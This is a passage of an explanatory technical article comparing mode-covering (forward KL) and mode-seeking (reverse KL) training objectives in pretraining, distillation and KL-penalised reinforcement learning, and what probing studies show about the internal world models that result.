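# Mode-covering and mode-seeking training objectives and the internal representations they produce

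## Training objectives, internal representations and world models

A training objective is the quantity that a learning algorithm raises or lowers by adjusting a neural network. Large generative models are mostly trained with two kinds of objective. A mode-covering objective penalises a network heavily for giving too little probability to anything in the data. A mode-seeking objective penalises it heavily for producing outputs that the target distribution excludes, and only lightly for omitting outputs that the distribution includes. Researchers disagree about which kind gives a network the more coherent internal model of the world that produced its data.

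Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks on 16 million games from the website Lichess solely to predict the next character in the written record of moves. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is trained to win by playing against itself. Both must represent where the pieces are, because the legal moves depend on it. Estimating the players' skill also helps a network predict moves, since it has to anticipate a weak player's blunders as well as a strong player's plans. Modelling the habits of mediocre players doesn't directly help a program trained to win, but it must distinguish won positions from drawn ones, including positions that no recorded game has reached. The comparison is only illustrative, because AlphaZero receives the current position as input, while Karvonen's networks receive only a list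 of moves.

### Models as probability distributions

A generative model is a probability distribution over possible outputs. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words (single characters in Karvonen's case). After any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the product of these probabilities over a text is the probability of the whole text. Here, q is the model's distribution and p is the target distribution, which the model would match if the training objective were optimised perfectly. A mode is a region of outputs with high probability, separated from other such regions by low probability. Among images of handwritten digits, clear 1s form one mode and clear 7s another, with few images in between.

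Maximum likelihood is the oldest recipe for fitting q. It picks the model under which the observed examples, taken together, are most probable, which amounts to raising the average of log q(x) over the examples. Engineers usually describe the same procedure as lowering the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σₓ p(x) log q(x)

Cross-entropy is the model's average surprisal on outputs drawn from the target. The entropy H(p) = −Σₓ p(x) log p(x) is the average surprisal that would remain even for a model that matched the target exactly.

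The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it comes in two directions:

Forward: KL(p || q) = Σₓ p(x) [log p(x) − log q(x)]

Reverse: KL(q || p) = Σₓ q(x) [log q(x) − log p(x)]

The forward divergence averages over outputs of the target p, and the reverse divergence averages over outputs of the model q. Both are zero only when p and q are identical, and otherwise their values generally differ. For example, if the target is a fair coin and the model gives heads a probability of 0.9, the forward divergence is about 0.51 and the reverse about 0.37, using natural logarithms.

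One line connects maximum likelihood to the forward direction:

KL(p || q) = Σₓ p(x) log p(x) − Σₓ p(x) log q(x) = H(p, q) − H(p)

Since H(p) does not depend on the model, any change that lowers the cross-entropy lowers the forward KL by the same amount. The blog post *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) adds a practical reason why this objective dominates. Forward KL is the only member of a broad family called f-divergences whose gradient one can estimate from samples of p alone, without knowing the probabilities that p assigns to them, and internet text comes in that form. The choice between forward and reverse KL matters most when the model cannot fit the target perfectly. Forward KL then favours spreading out over all the modes, while reverse KL favours settling on some of them.

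### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pretraining applies maximum likelihood to a very large body of text, one token at a time. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss on a smaller set of chosen example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates outputs, each output receives a score, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The score may come from a second network fitted to human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, known as the reference model. Maximising reward with this penalty is equivalent to minimising a reverse KL whose target is the reference model's distribution reweighted towards high reward.

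Pretraining and reinforcement learning differ in at least four respects: the direction of the KL divergence (forward for pretraining, reverse for reinforcement learning), the target, the source of the training samples and the density of the training signal. A difference between the resulting models therefore need not be an effect of the direction. Samples are on-policy if the current model generates them, and off-policy if they come from elsewhere. The signal is dense if each token gets its own correction, and sparse if a whole attempt gets a single score. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* separates the last two respects with an unusual combination of on-policy samples and a dense signal. A student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model grades every token of it.

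| Method | Direction | Target | Source of samples | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | forward | collected text | mostly people | dense |
| SFT on chosen examples | forward | the chosen responses | people or another model | dense |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | forward | starting model, restricted to correct answers | starting model, then a filter | dense |
| RL with a KL penalty | reverse | reference model, reweighted by reward | current model | sparse |
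| On-policy distillation | reverse, token by token | the teacher's distribution | current model | dense |

The third and fourth rows can share a target. If the reward is pass or fail, then as the KL penalty weakens, the target of reinforcement learning approaches the starting model restricted to correct answers, which is the distribution the filter produces. SFT and reinforcement learning then approach the same distribution from opposite directions, so a difference in their outcomes cannot be due to their targets.

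The density of the training signal alone may matter a good deal. Thinking Machines cite results from Alibaba's Qwen3 team, which tried two ways of improving a small model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800. Both methods use on-policy samples and a reverse KL, so neither the sampling nor the divergence explains the gap. However, the methods differ in their target as well as in density. A fair comparison also has to keep the model's capacity, or how much it can represent, fixed.

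### Representations, probes and the term "world model"

A representation is the pattern of activations, the numbers passed between a network's layers, that encodes the network's input for later computation. To find out what a representation contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one given fact from the activations. Most probes are linear, so that they have little capacity to compute the fact themselves.

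Karvonen took a network trained to predict chess games and trained a linear probe for each of the 64 squares to identify which piece, if any, stood there. On games held out from training, the probes were right 99.6% of the time. Many squares are easy to guess, so the fairer baseline is the 74.7% that probes achieved on an untrained network of the same design. The trained network also represents the players' skill. Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for the untrained network.

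A successful probe shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. Karvonen therefore erased a piece from the activations while leaving the written moves unchanged. The edit raised the share of the larger network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from about 41% to 92%. The network evidently uses its internal board to choose moves.

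Many researchers would call that board a world model, but the term has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) reports that it is used for video generators, learned simulators, predictors of an environment's dynamics, and systems that predict observations and actions together. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses "world modeling" to mean the ability to predict what comes next in arbitrary documents. In that sense, the finding that reward training harms world modelling is about prediction and does not show what happens to any internal map.

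Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a stricter test. Let w be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into the network's input, and f₁ the part of the network that computes the activations. The activations contain a world model if there is a simplified description φ(w) of the world and a simple function g, such as a linear probe, with

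φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

The probe recovers from the activations the same description that direct observation of the world would give. The network has learned the model only if no function as simple as the probe could compute that description directly from the input. The definition deliberately leaves out accuracy, because a lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses from the list of moves, yet it seems unhelpful to credit the table with a model of the game.

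Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider only states and leave the effects of actions to later work. Comparing training objectives requires both, so a world model here means internal states and transitions that represent the states and dynamics of the process that produces the data or environment.

### Coherent models and consistent outputs

"Coherent" has two meanings in this debate. It can describe a world model whose states and transitions agree with one another and with the real process, even in unusual cases. It can also mean output consistency, where a model's outputs keep to one plan or position, within a text or across many samples. Consistent outputs don't require a coherent world model, since an essay can follow its outline from beginning to end and still rest on a confused understanding of its subject.

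Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, made the first meaning precise for worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules. A model must allow the same continuations after two histories exactly when those histories lead to the same state. Checking only whether the next step is legal is too weak a test. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board.

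Their main experiment used taxi rides through Manhattan. They trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. They trained one network only on shortest routes and another on random walks. Judged by output alone, the shortest-route network was excellent, since 97% of its routes between new pairs of points were the shortest possible. The random-walk network produced meandering routes that often overshot the destination and looped back.

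The ranking of the two networks reverses for their internal representations. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) tried to read the taxi's current intersection by matching the activations to the average pattern for each intersection. This worked with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk network, but only 12.7% in the shortest-route network. The reading method accounts for part of that gap, since a trained linear probe located the taxi in the shortest-route network 92.3% of the time. In a harder test, they edited the encoded position. The edit usually redirected the next move correctly for 94.0% of intersections in the random-walk network, compared with 14.9% in the shortest-route network. When they forced detours on three moves in four, the random-walk network still completed 63.1% of its rides, while the shortest-route network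 completed none.

Vafa and colleagues judged even the random-walk network incoherent because a map rebuilt from its outputs contained streets that could not exist. Beckmann and colleagues attribute those errors to the network losing track of its position, and find that its internal map is accurate. The network encodes thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns. Late in a long ride, far from the goal, the signal for the current position weakens until the signal for a wrong intersection can override it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. A definition of coherence that includes unusual cases should count this loss of position as a partial failure.

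Both networks were trained by maximum likelihood, so these results don't compare forward KL with reverse KL. The networks also differed in size and amount of data, as well as in the kind of route. A third network, the same size as the random-walk network, helps narrow down the cause. It processed more tokens in training (about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, counting repeats) but saw only slightly varied shortest routes. The same matching method read 17.1% of intersections reliably. The variety of the routes, a property of the target distribution, looks like the main cause, though the third network's data also contained fewer distinct rides.

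### The two rival claims

The argument for coverage starts from the fact that minimizing cross-entropy also minimizes forward KL. A model that ignores a hidden fact affecting what comes next predicts worse and has a higher loss, so training favors tracking any such fact. A model that fits perfectly must make the same predictions as an ideal observer, whose predictions depend on its belief state, the probabilities it gives to the hidden states of the process after seeing the data so far. In a related result for worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules, Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that allows exactly the valid next tokens after every possible history also allows exactly the valid sequences. Nobody has to decide in advance which facts matter, which is valuable when the later uses of a model are unknown. On this view, a network trained only to win may discard information that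 doesn't affect its reward.

The opposing argument is that a network has limited capacity, and predicting details that no decision depends on leaves less of it for the details that matter. Training for a goal lets the network learn only the details relevant to that goal. For an agent, two models of an environment are value-equivalent if they give the same value calculations, even if they predict different events, so the agent can use the one that needs less capacity. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, add that next-token prediction encourages models to learn shortcuts. A model trained on a list of sums can lower its loss by learning that an equals sign follows a plus sign and a number, without learning to add.

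Han and colleagues' evidence comes from Go on a 9×9 board. A network trained from scratch to win beat a network trained to imitate the top 100 players in every game. It also won 66% of games against an imitator further trained by reinforcement learning with a mild KL penalty, and 92% when the penalty was stricter. Han and colleagues measured playing strength but did not probe what the networks represented. They also accept that, without the penalty and with unlimited training, training from scratch and imitation followed by reinforcement learning could lead to the same play.

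One can accept that full coverage wastes capacity on detail without concluding that reinforcement learning is the remedy. The essay *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* recounts a similar complaint by the computer scientist Yann LeCun about video models that predict every pixel. He still favours prediction, but would have models predict a learned summary of future frames instead of the frames themselves.

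The two claims conflict less than they seem to. The argument for coverage, in its strong form, applies to a network that fits the data perfectly and so can't omit anything that affects the data, while the argument for goals applies to a network that fits imperfectly and has to leave something out. Much of the disagreement is about how far real networks are from a perfect fit, and whether the rewards people actually write are broad enough to make an imperfect network keep the right things.

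## How forward and reverse KL divergence behave

### Missing mass and misplaced mass

A model that cannot match its target exactly misses mass, by giving too little probability to outputs that the target contains, and misplaces mass, by giving too much to outputs that the target nearly excludes. The two errors always occur together because probabilities sum to one, but forward and reverse KL weigh them very differently. If p is the target distribution and q is the model's, each output x contributes p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)] to forward KL and q(x) log[q(x)/p(x)] to reverse KL.

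Suppose the target gives an output a probability of 0.1 and the model gives it only 0.001. The output's term in forward KL is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the model's probability falls to one in a million, the term rises to about 1.15, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. With the original probabilities, the output's term in reverse KL is 0.001 × log 0.01, or about −0.005, and it approaches zero as the model's probability does. If the model instead gives the output 0.1 and the target gives it 0.001, the output adds almost nothing to forward KL and about 0.46 to reverse KL.

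Reverse KL penalises omissions, but only indirectly. If a model drops a mode that holds a fraction m of the target's mass and keeps everything else in the right proportions, all its remaining probabilities are too high by a factor of 1/(1 − m), so the reverse KL is −log(1 − m). This is 0.01 nats when the dropped mode holds 1% of the mass, and 0.69 nats when it holds half. The forward KL is infinite in both cases.

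Much of the vocabulary for this asymmetry comes from approximate inference, which replaces a complicated distribution with one that is easier to compute with. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) calls reverse KL "zero-forcing", because a zero in p forces a zero in q, and describes the resulting behaviour as mode-seeking. It takes the terms "inclusive" for forward KL and "exclusive" for reverse KL from a 2000 paper by Frey and colleagues. The notes *Minimizing KL divergences* (2007) call forward KL "zero-avoiding", because q must avoid zero wherever p is positive. Some lecture slides use that label for reverse KL, so checking the formula is safer than relying on the name.

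Textbooks by Christopher Bishop (2006) and Kevin Murphy (2012) spread the ideas further. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) cites Bishop for the standard illustration, a single Gaussian fitted to a mixture of Gaussians. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) takes the names "forward" and "reverse" from Murphy. The blog post *KL-Divergence as an Objective Function* offers a mnemonic for telling the two directions apart: "When the truth comes first, you get the whole truth".

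### One Gaussian fitted to two

Let the target be an equal mixture of two Gaussians, N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), where the first number is the mean and the second the variance. The model is a single Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², so it cannot match the target. Fuge (2025), in *Measuring Distribution Distances*, gives the forward KL from any target to a Gaussian:

KL(p || q) = −H(p) + log(σ√(2π)) + [Var(p) + (E(p) − μ)²] / (2σ²)

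The entropy H(p) is constant, so only the target's mean and variance affect the fit, and the best-fitting Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the target. Here the mean is 0 and the variance is 10, of which 1 comes from the spread within each component and 9 from the components' distance from the centre. The fitted curve therefore peaks at the midpoint, where the target has almost no density. The model's density there is 0.126, about 28 times the target's 0.0044.

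Reverse KL has no such simple formula for this target, because it involves the average of log p over the model's own samples. A numerical search finds two equally good solutions, each almost identical to one of the components. The table compares the broad fit with a fit to the right-hand component, in nats.

| Fitted Gaussian | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 10), covering both modes | 0.46 | 0.94 |
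| N(3, 1), covering one mode | 8.31 | 0.69 |

The entropy H(p) is 2.108. Each component has an entropy of 1.419, uncertainty about which component a sample comes from adds log 2, or 0.693, and the slight overlap between the components subtracts 0.004. For the broad fit, the other two terms of the formula add up to 2.570, and subtracting H(p) gives a forward KL divergence of 0.462. For the one-mode fit, those terms are 0.919 and (10 + 9)/2, and the same subtraction gives 8.311.

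In the reverse direction, the target's density is half the model's almost everywhere that N(3, 1) has any mass, so the average log ratio is log 2 less the same 0.004, or 0.689. For the broad fit, log q averages −2.570 and log p averages −3.508, giving a reverse KL of 0.938. Using the best standard deviation for a Gaussian centred on zero, about 2.75, only reduces this to 0.84.

The values in the reverse column differ much less than those in the forward column. Moving the components out to −6 and 6 widens the contrast, raising the forward KL of a one-mode fit to about 35 while its reverse KL stays at 0.69. The name "mode-seeking" is slightly misleading, because a peak's height doesn't determine whether the fit keeps it. When Minka fitted a Gaussian to a mixture of a tall, narrow peak and a short, wide one, strongly exclusive divergences kept the short, wide peak, which had more total mass.

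A second example from Minka is closer to the question of coherent world models. Two binary variables are always equal: both are 0 with probability 1/4 and both are 1 with probability 3/4. The model has to treat them as independent. Minimising forward KL gives each variable the right probabilities on its own, but 3/8 of the model's samples are then pairs that cannot occur. Minimising reverse KL gives a model that always produces a pair of 1s, which is a possible state, but the model never produces the other one. Both models are defective as world models. Minka concluded that neither approximation is better in itself, and that the choice depends on which properties of the target one needs to preserve.

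### When the model can match the target

If the model in the first example could use two Gaussians instead of one, the contrast would disappear, because the model could match the target exactly and both divergences would be zero. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that the familiar contrast between mode covering and mode seeking depends on a restrictive family of models, and that a flexible family can closely approximate a complicated target by minimising either divergence. They make this point to correct common intuitions about KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

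Near the target, even the paths of training agree. Write q(x) = p(x)[1 + ε(x)], with ε small. Both divergences are then approximately

½ Σₓ p(x) ε(x)²

For the fair coin discussed earlier, the two divergences differ clearly when the model gives heads a probability of 0.9, but both are 0.00020 when it gives heads 0.51. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that a network learns the same way under either objective if it starts close to its target and can represent it.

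Real training falls short of this ideal in several ways, and limited capacity is the best studied. Zucchet and Linderman built a toy language model in which a single weight matrix has to produce a next-token distribution for every one of many contexts. With few contexts, the model could match its teacher, and the direction made almost no difference. With more contexts, forward KL always gave the model a higher entropy than the teacher, meaning that its predictions were more spread out. Reverse KL usually gave it a lower entropy. When the contexts became very numerous, however, or the teacher's predictions very diffuse, reverse KL raised the entropy too. Rewriting the divergence helps explain this:

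KL(q || p) = −Σₓ q(x) log p(x) − H(q)

A model lowers the first term of reverse KL by avoiding outputs that are improbable under the target, and lowers the second by spreading its probability more widely. If the target is nearly flat, the first term is nearly the same for every output, so the second dominates. Reverse KL is therefore mode-seeking only when the target has pronounced enough modes and the model can fit them reasonably well.

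Zucchet and Linderman prove that when a network with the usual output layer of a language model is trained to a local optimum of forward KL, its average entropy equals the target's entropy plus the remaining forward KL. The same rule holds in the Gaussian example, where 2.570 = 2.108 + 0.462. A model's entropy should therefore equal its cross-entropy loss, which one can check without knowing the target's probabilities. The OLMo 2 open language models closely match this prediction on the data they were last trained on, both after pretraining and after supervised fine-tuning. Zucchet and Linderman infer that pretrained models tend to assign probability outside the range of their data. But the rule shows only that such models are too uncertain on average, and some of the excess uncertainty could be spread over sensible continuations.

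Finite data also limits coverage. Maximum likelihood fits the model to a sample, and a mode that accounts for one output in 10,000 is absent from about 90% of samples of 1,000. Minimising forward KL on such a sample does not push the model to cover the missing mode. A sufficiently flexible model could even minimise the loss by memorising its examples and giving everything else a probability of zero. Its forward KL would then be zero when measured from the sample but infinite when measured from the true distribution. How well a network trained by maximum likelihood covers unseen cases therefore depends on how it generalises, which the divergence does not determine.

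Training also stops before it reaches the optimum, and here the direction matters even for a model with ample capacity. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, compare the gradients with respect to a token's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. For a token v, they are:

Forward: q(v) − p(v)

Reverse: q(v) [log(q(v)/p(v)) − KL(q || p)]

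The factor q(v) in front of the reverse gradient makes a neglected token hard to recover. Suppose there are only two tokens, the target gives each a probability of 0.5, and the model gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The forward gradient for the neglected token is −0.499, while the reverse gradient is −0.007, about 70 times weaker. A short training run with reverse KL might therefore leave out half of the target's probability, even though the model could represent the target perfectly.

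Something similar may have happened in early experiments described in the blog post *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL*, where pretraining used reverse KL by mistake. The models quickly collapsed onto a few modes. Their reverse KL improved while their forward KL got worse, and their outputs became more alike. The post gives no figures, so the evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the gradients.

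### Mode dropping in adversarial networks

One can't infer from dropped modes that a model was trained with a mode-seeking divergence, because dropped modes can have other causes, as generative adversarial networks (GANs) show. A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that turns random noise into samples and a discriminator that scores samples by whether they look real. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, compared this kind of training with maximum likelihood and reverse KL by how much of the data each tends to cover.

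In theory, the discriminator acts as a learned measure of the distance between the generator's distribution and the data. If it can represent any function and is trained to its optimum before each generator update, the original GAN loss is equivalent to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares both distributions with their average. Under the same assumptions, other losses yield forward or reverse KL.

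In practice, GANs often drop modes, even when trained with a loss designed to minimize forward KL, which should be infinite if the model omits a mode entirely. Reverse KL wouldn't explain this either, because at its optimum a model leaves out modes only if it lacks the capacity to cover them, and GAN generators often leave out modes they have the capacity to produce.

The training procedure offers a better explanation. Each generator update uses the current discriminator, which is not the ideal one. Against any fixed discriminator, the generator's best response is to put all its probability on the output with the highest score. The discriminator then learns to reject that output, and the generator moves to another. The generator can keep cycling through the modes without ever covering them all at once. A discriminator of limited capacity may also fail to detect that a mode is missing. Similarly,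 if a language model's outputs have become narrow, the cause could be the divergence, but it could also be a narrow target or the training dynamics.

### Distilling a language model from a fixed teacher

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. It provides the cleanest comparison of forward and reverse KL because both use the same fixed teacher as the target. The teacher's probabilities are also known, so researchers can compute either divergence exactly.

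In 2023, Yuxian Gu and colleagues introduced MiniLLM, an influential method that minimises reverse KL over whole responses generated by the student. The rationale was that a small student cannot reproduce everything a large teacher might generate, and does better to avoid text that is improbable under the teacher. The same year, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues proposed generalised knowledge distillation, which also trains on student-generated text. This is meant to reduce exposure bias, the mismatch between the teacher-generated text used in training and the student's own text, which it must continue when in use. The method allows different choices of divergence. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) cites it for combining student-generated text with forward KL at each token.

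Reverse KL and on-policy sampling nevertheless became closely associated, and Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, explain why. The KL divergence between two distributions over responses splits into a sum over token positions. With s for the prefix, meaning the prompt and the response so far, p for the teacher and q for the student:

KL(p || q) = Σₜ E[KL(p(·|s) || q(·|s))], with prefixes written by the teacher

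KL(q || p) = Σₜ E[KL(q(·|s) || p(·|s))], with prefixes written by the student

When the KL divergence is defined over whole responses, its direction determines whether the teacher or the student generates the prefixes. When it is defined over single tokens, a developer can combine either direction with either source of prefixes, which gives four methods. The usual on-policy method doesn't exactly minimise reverse KL over responses because, as Piskorz and colleagues point out, its updates don't account for how changing the student also changes which prefixes it generates.

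### Separating direction from sampling

Three studies from 2026 tested all four combinations, but they measured only the students' outputs and did not probe their representations. Zhao and colleagues distilled Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters into one with 0.6 billion, using mathematics problems. The table shows their results on the MATH500 test with the 4-billion-parameter teacher and training responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Each student attempted every problem three times, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response.

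| Prefixes written by | Direction | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in three attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | forward | 46.4% | 60.7% | 2,031 |
| Student | reverse | 47.4% | 60.0% | 8,189 |
| Teacher | forward | 42.1% | 57.1% | 6,257 |
| Teacher | reverse | 43.5% | 56.1% | 7,951 |

Student-written prefixes improved accuracy by about four percentage points with both forward and reverse KL. Reverse KL raised average accuracy by roughly one point over forward KL but slightly reduced the share of problems solved at least once, which suggests less variety among the attempts. It also caused the students' entropy to nearly collapse and their responses to run to the length limit. With training responses of only 128 tokens, reverse KL had a much larger advantage (42.7% against 34.3% with student-written prefixes), and responses did not run to the limit.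 Zhao and colleagues found that a mixture of the two divergences weighted towards forward KL kept most of the accuracy of reverse KL while keeping entropy and length under control.

Zucchet and Linderman measured entropy directly, also with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for each of three teachers and for both sources of prefixes. On-policy sampling raised entropy slightly, but the direction of the KL had an effect two to three times larger. In these runs, the loss of diversity that many people had associated with on-policy distillation came from the reverse KL that usually accompanies it. They ran each condition only once, though the pattern was the same for every teacher.

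The effect on accuracy is less settled. Piskorz and colleagues distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into a 1-billion-parameter student on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, with three runs per condition. Forward KL averaged 71–73% accuracy regardless of the source of the prefixes and at both learning rates tested, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. The best on-policy and off-policy results were nearly equal, at 72% and 73%. These results seem to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found a consistent advantage for reverse KL.

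Learning rates might account for part of the disagreement. Piskorz and colleagues used rates 20 and 100 times higher than Zhao and colleagues did, and reverse KL proved sensitive to the rate. In a further experiment by Piskorz and colleagues with longer mathematical answers, on-policy reverse KL at the lower rate achieved the best accuracy, although each condition had only one run. The studies also differed in their models, tasks and amounts of training, so this explanation remains a guess.

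To examine the role of sampling in more detail, Piskorz and colleagues varied the source of the prefixes continuously, from text that strongly favoured the teacher's choices to text that strongly favoured the student's. The task was to reach a target number by combining three given numbers. With forward KL, accuracy stayed above 80% throughout. With reverse KL at the lower learning rate, accuracy was good for student-favoured text but deteriorated for teacher-favoured text. The gradients suggest that this is because forward KL corrects the student wherever the two models disagree, while reverse KL mostly corrects tokens that the student favours and the teacher does not, which are easier to find in the student's own text. Among students with similar accuracy on a single attempt, those trained with forward KL solved more problems when allowed ten attempts.

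When the same students were tested on a harder version of the task with four numbers, those trained on more of their own text (on-policy sampling) did better by 10–15%, whichever KL direction the training had used. This is probably the more interesting result for the question of world models, since solving harder variants requires more than reproducing familiar answers. But the test only measures performance, and the students may have learned better search habits without a better internal model of arithmetic.

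The two choices can also interact. When Piskorz and colleagues instructed the teacher to reason in Spanish, nearly all the students switched to Spanish, but those trained with reverse KL on their own text mostly continued in English. The suggested explanation is that once a response begins in English, the teacher still gives a reasonable probability to an English continuation, even when instructed to use Spanish. Because reverse KL is mode-seeking, the student can then stay with the English mode and ignore the Spanish one, which keeps it from picking up an incidental habit of the teacher's.

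Narrower outputs can hurt a model if training continues. Zhao and colleagues followed distillation with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A student distilled on-policy with reverse KL started at about 45% on MATH500 and fell to 36%, while its forward-KL counterpart rose from about 40% to 45%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to low entropy, which leaves the student few alternatives to explore. Similarly, at the lower learning rate tested by Piskorz and colleagues, students distilled with reverse KL improved quickly under reinforcement learning and then collapsed. But at the higher rate, students distilled with reverse KL on the teacher's text finished among the best, so the direction of the KL divergence alone does not determine how well a model can be trained further.

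All these comparisons assume a fixed teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that receives extra information, such as feedback on its answer, and it may change as the student does. Zucchet and Linderman found that reverse KL made entropy collapse in this setting, because each loss of variety in the student passed to the next teacher and then back to the student. With a divergence halfway between forward and reverse, entropy also collapsed when the teacher was always the latest version of the student, but not when the teacher followed the student slowly.

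## Reinforcement learning as matching a reward-shaped distribution

### The reward-tilted target

In distillation, the teacher's probabilities are the target. Reinforcement learning has no teacher, but once developers add a KL penalty, the reward and the reference model together define a target distribution. Let q₀ be the reference model's distribution, r(x) the reward for an output x, and β the strength of the penalty. Training then maximises

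J(q) = Σₓ q(x) r(x) − β KL(q || q₀)

To find the optimum, multiply each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescale the results so that they sum to one:

p(x) = q₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σₓ q₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

Solving this for the reward gives r(x) = β [log p(x) − log q₀(x) + log Z]. Substituting that into J makes the terms in log q₀ cancel, which leaves

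J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q || p)

The first term is constant, so maximising the objective means minimising a reverse KL to p. That divergence is zero only when q equals p, so the reward-tilted distribution p is the unique optimum. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) prove this in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. The reverse KL to p is different from the KL penalty in the objective, which measures how far q is from the reference model.

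Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for p as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and p as the posterior. On this view, developers first choose a target distribution and then try to approximate it. A model can therefore end up narrow because its target is narrow or because training failed to match a broad one. Much of the disagreement about lost diversity in reinforcement learning is about which of these happened.

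Without the penalty, there is no such target, and any model that produces only top-scoring outputs is optimal. If a single output scores highest, the optimal model produces only that output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley stress that this would be true even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration.

With the KL penalty, the target can have any number of modes. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a reward of β log[p(x)/q₀(x)] makes any chosen distribution p the optimum, and uses a mixture of Gaussians as an example. So the reverse KL in the objective does not by itself imply a narrow result.

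### An example with three answers

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, the target multiplies the probabilities of A and B by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before rescaling.

| Rewards for A, B, C | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 8% | 2% | 90% |
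| 1, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 79.97% | 19.99% | 0.04% |
| 1, 1.2, 0 | 0.1 | 35.1% | 64.9% | 0.02% |
| 1, 1.2, 0 | 0.01 | 8 in a billion | almost 100% | practically 0 |

When A and B earn the same reward, they keep the 4:1 ratio they had in the reference model. Raising B's reward to 1.2 makes B the more probable answer. Lowering β to 0.01 as well reduces A's probability to almost zero, even though A is still correct and earns a reward of 1.

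The reference model's 90% for the wrong answer may have accurately predicted what people write. The target no longer predicts this, but it preserves the reference model's relative probabilities among outputs with equal rewards.

However, the objective barely enforces that preservation. With equal rewards and β = 0.1, the highest possible value of J is 0.770. A model that always answers A scores 0.747, so dropping B entirely lowers J by only 0.022. This difference is β times the reverse KL of −log 0.8, so at β = 0.01 it falls to about 0.002. Small errors in estimating the reward could easily hide a difference that small.

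### How the target determines coverage

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target usually matters more for coverage than the direction of the KL divergence. They compare the probabilities of two outputs under the target, where the constant Z cancels:

log[p(x)/p(y)] = log[q₀(x)/q₀(y)] + [r(x) − r(y)]/β

If two outputs are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the better one becomes e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times more probable. A model that collapses onto the better output has optimised the objective correctly, so a better optimiser or more exploration would not prevent the collapse.

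The formula also implies that two outputs are equally probable when their reward gap equals β times the log of the ratio of their reference probabilities. At β = 0.1, B is as probable as A when its reward is 0.139 higher. In a simulation with two rewarded modes, GX-Chen and colleagues predicted that the model's preference would switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the switch occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

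When correct answers all receive the same reward, as in most training on mathematics problems, the second term is zero and β has no effect on the ratio. The target therefore keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers, so it neither raises rare ones relative to common ones nor narrows the distribution among them. If a model trained with pass-or-fail rewards loses correct answers that its reference model produced fairly often, the target alone cannot explain the loss.

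### Reversing the penalty

An apparently obvious remedy is to replace the penalty with β KL(q₀ || q), in the hope that a forward KL will make the model cover more modes. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this does not turn training into forward-KL minimisation. For a fixed target h, the gradient that reduces KL(h || q) is Σₓ h(x) ∇log q(x). With the reversed penalty, the gradient of the whole objective is

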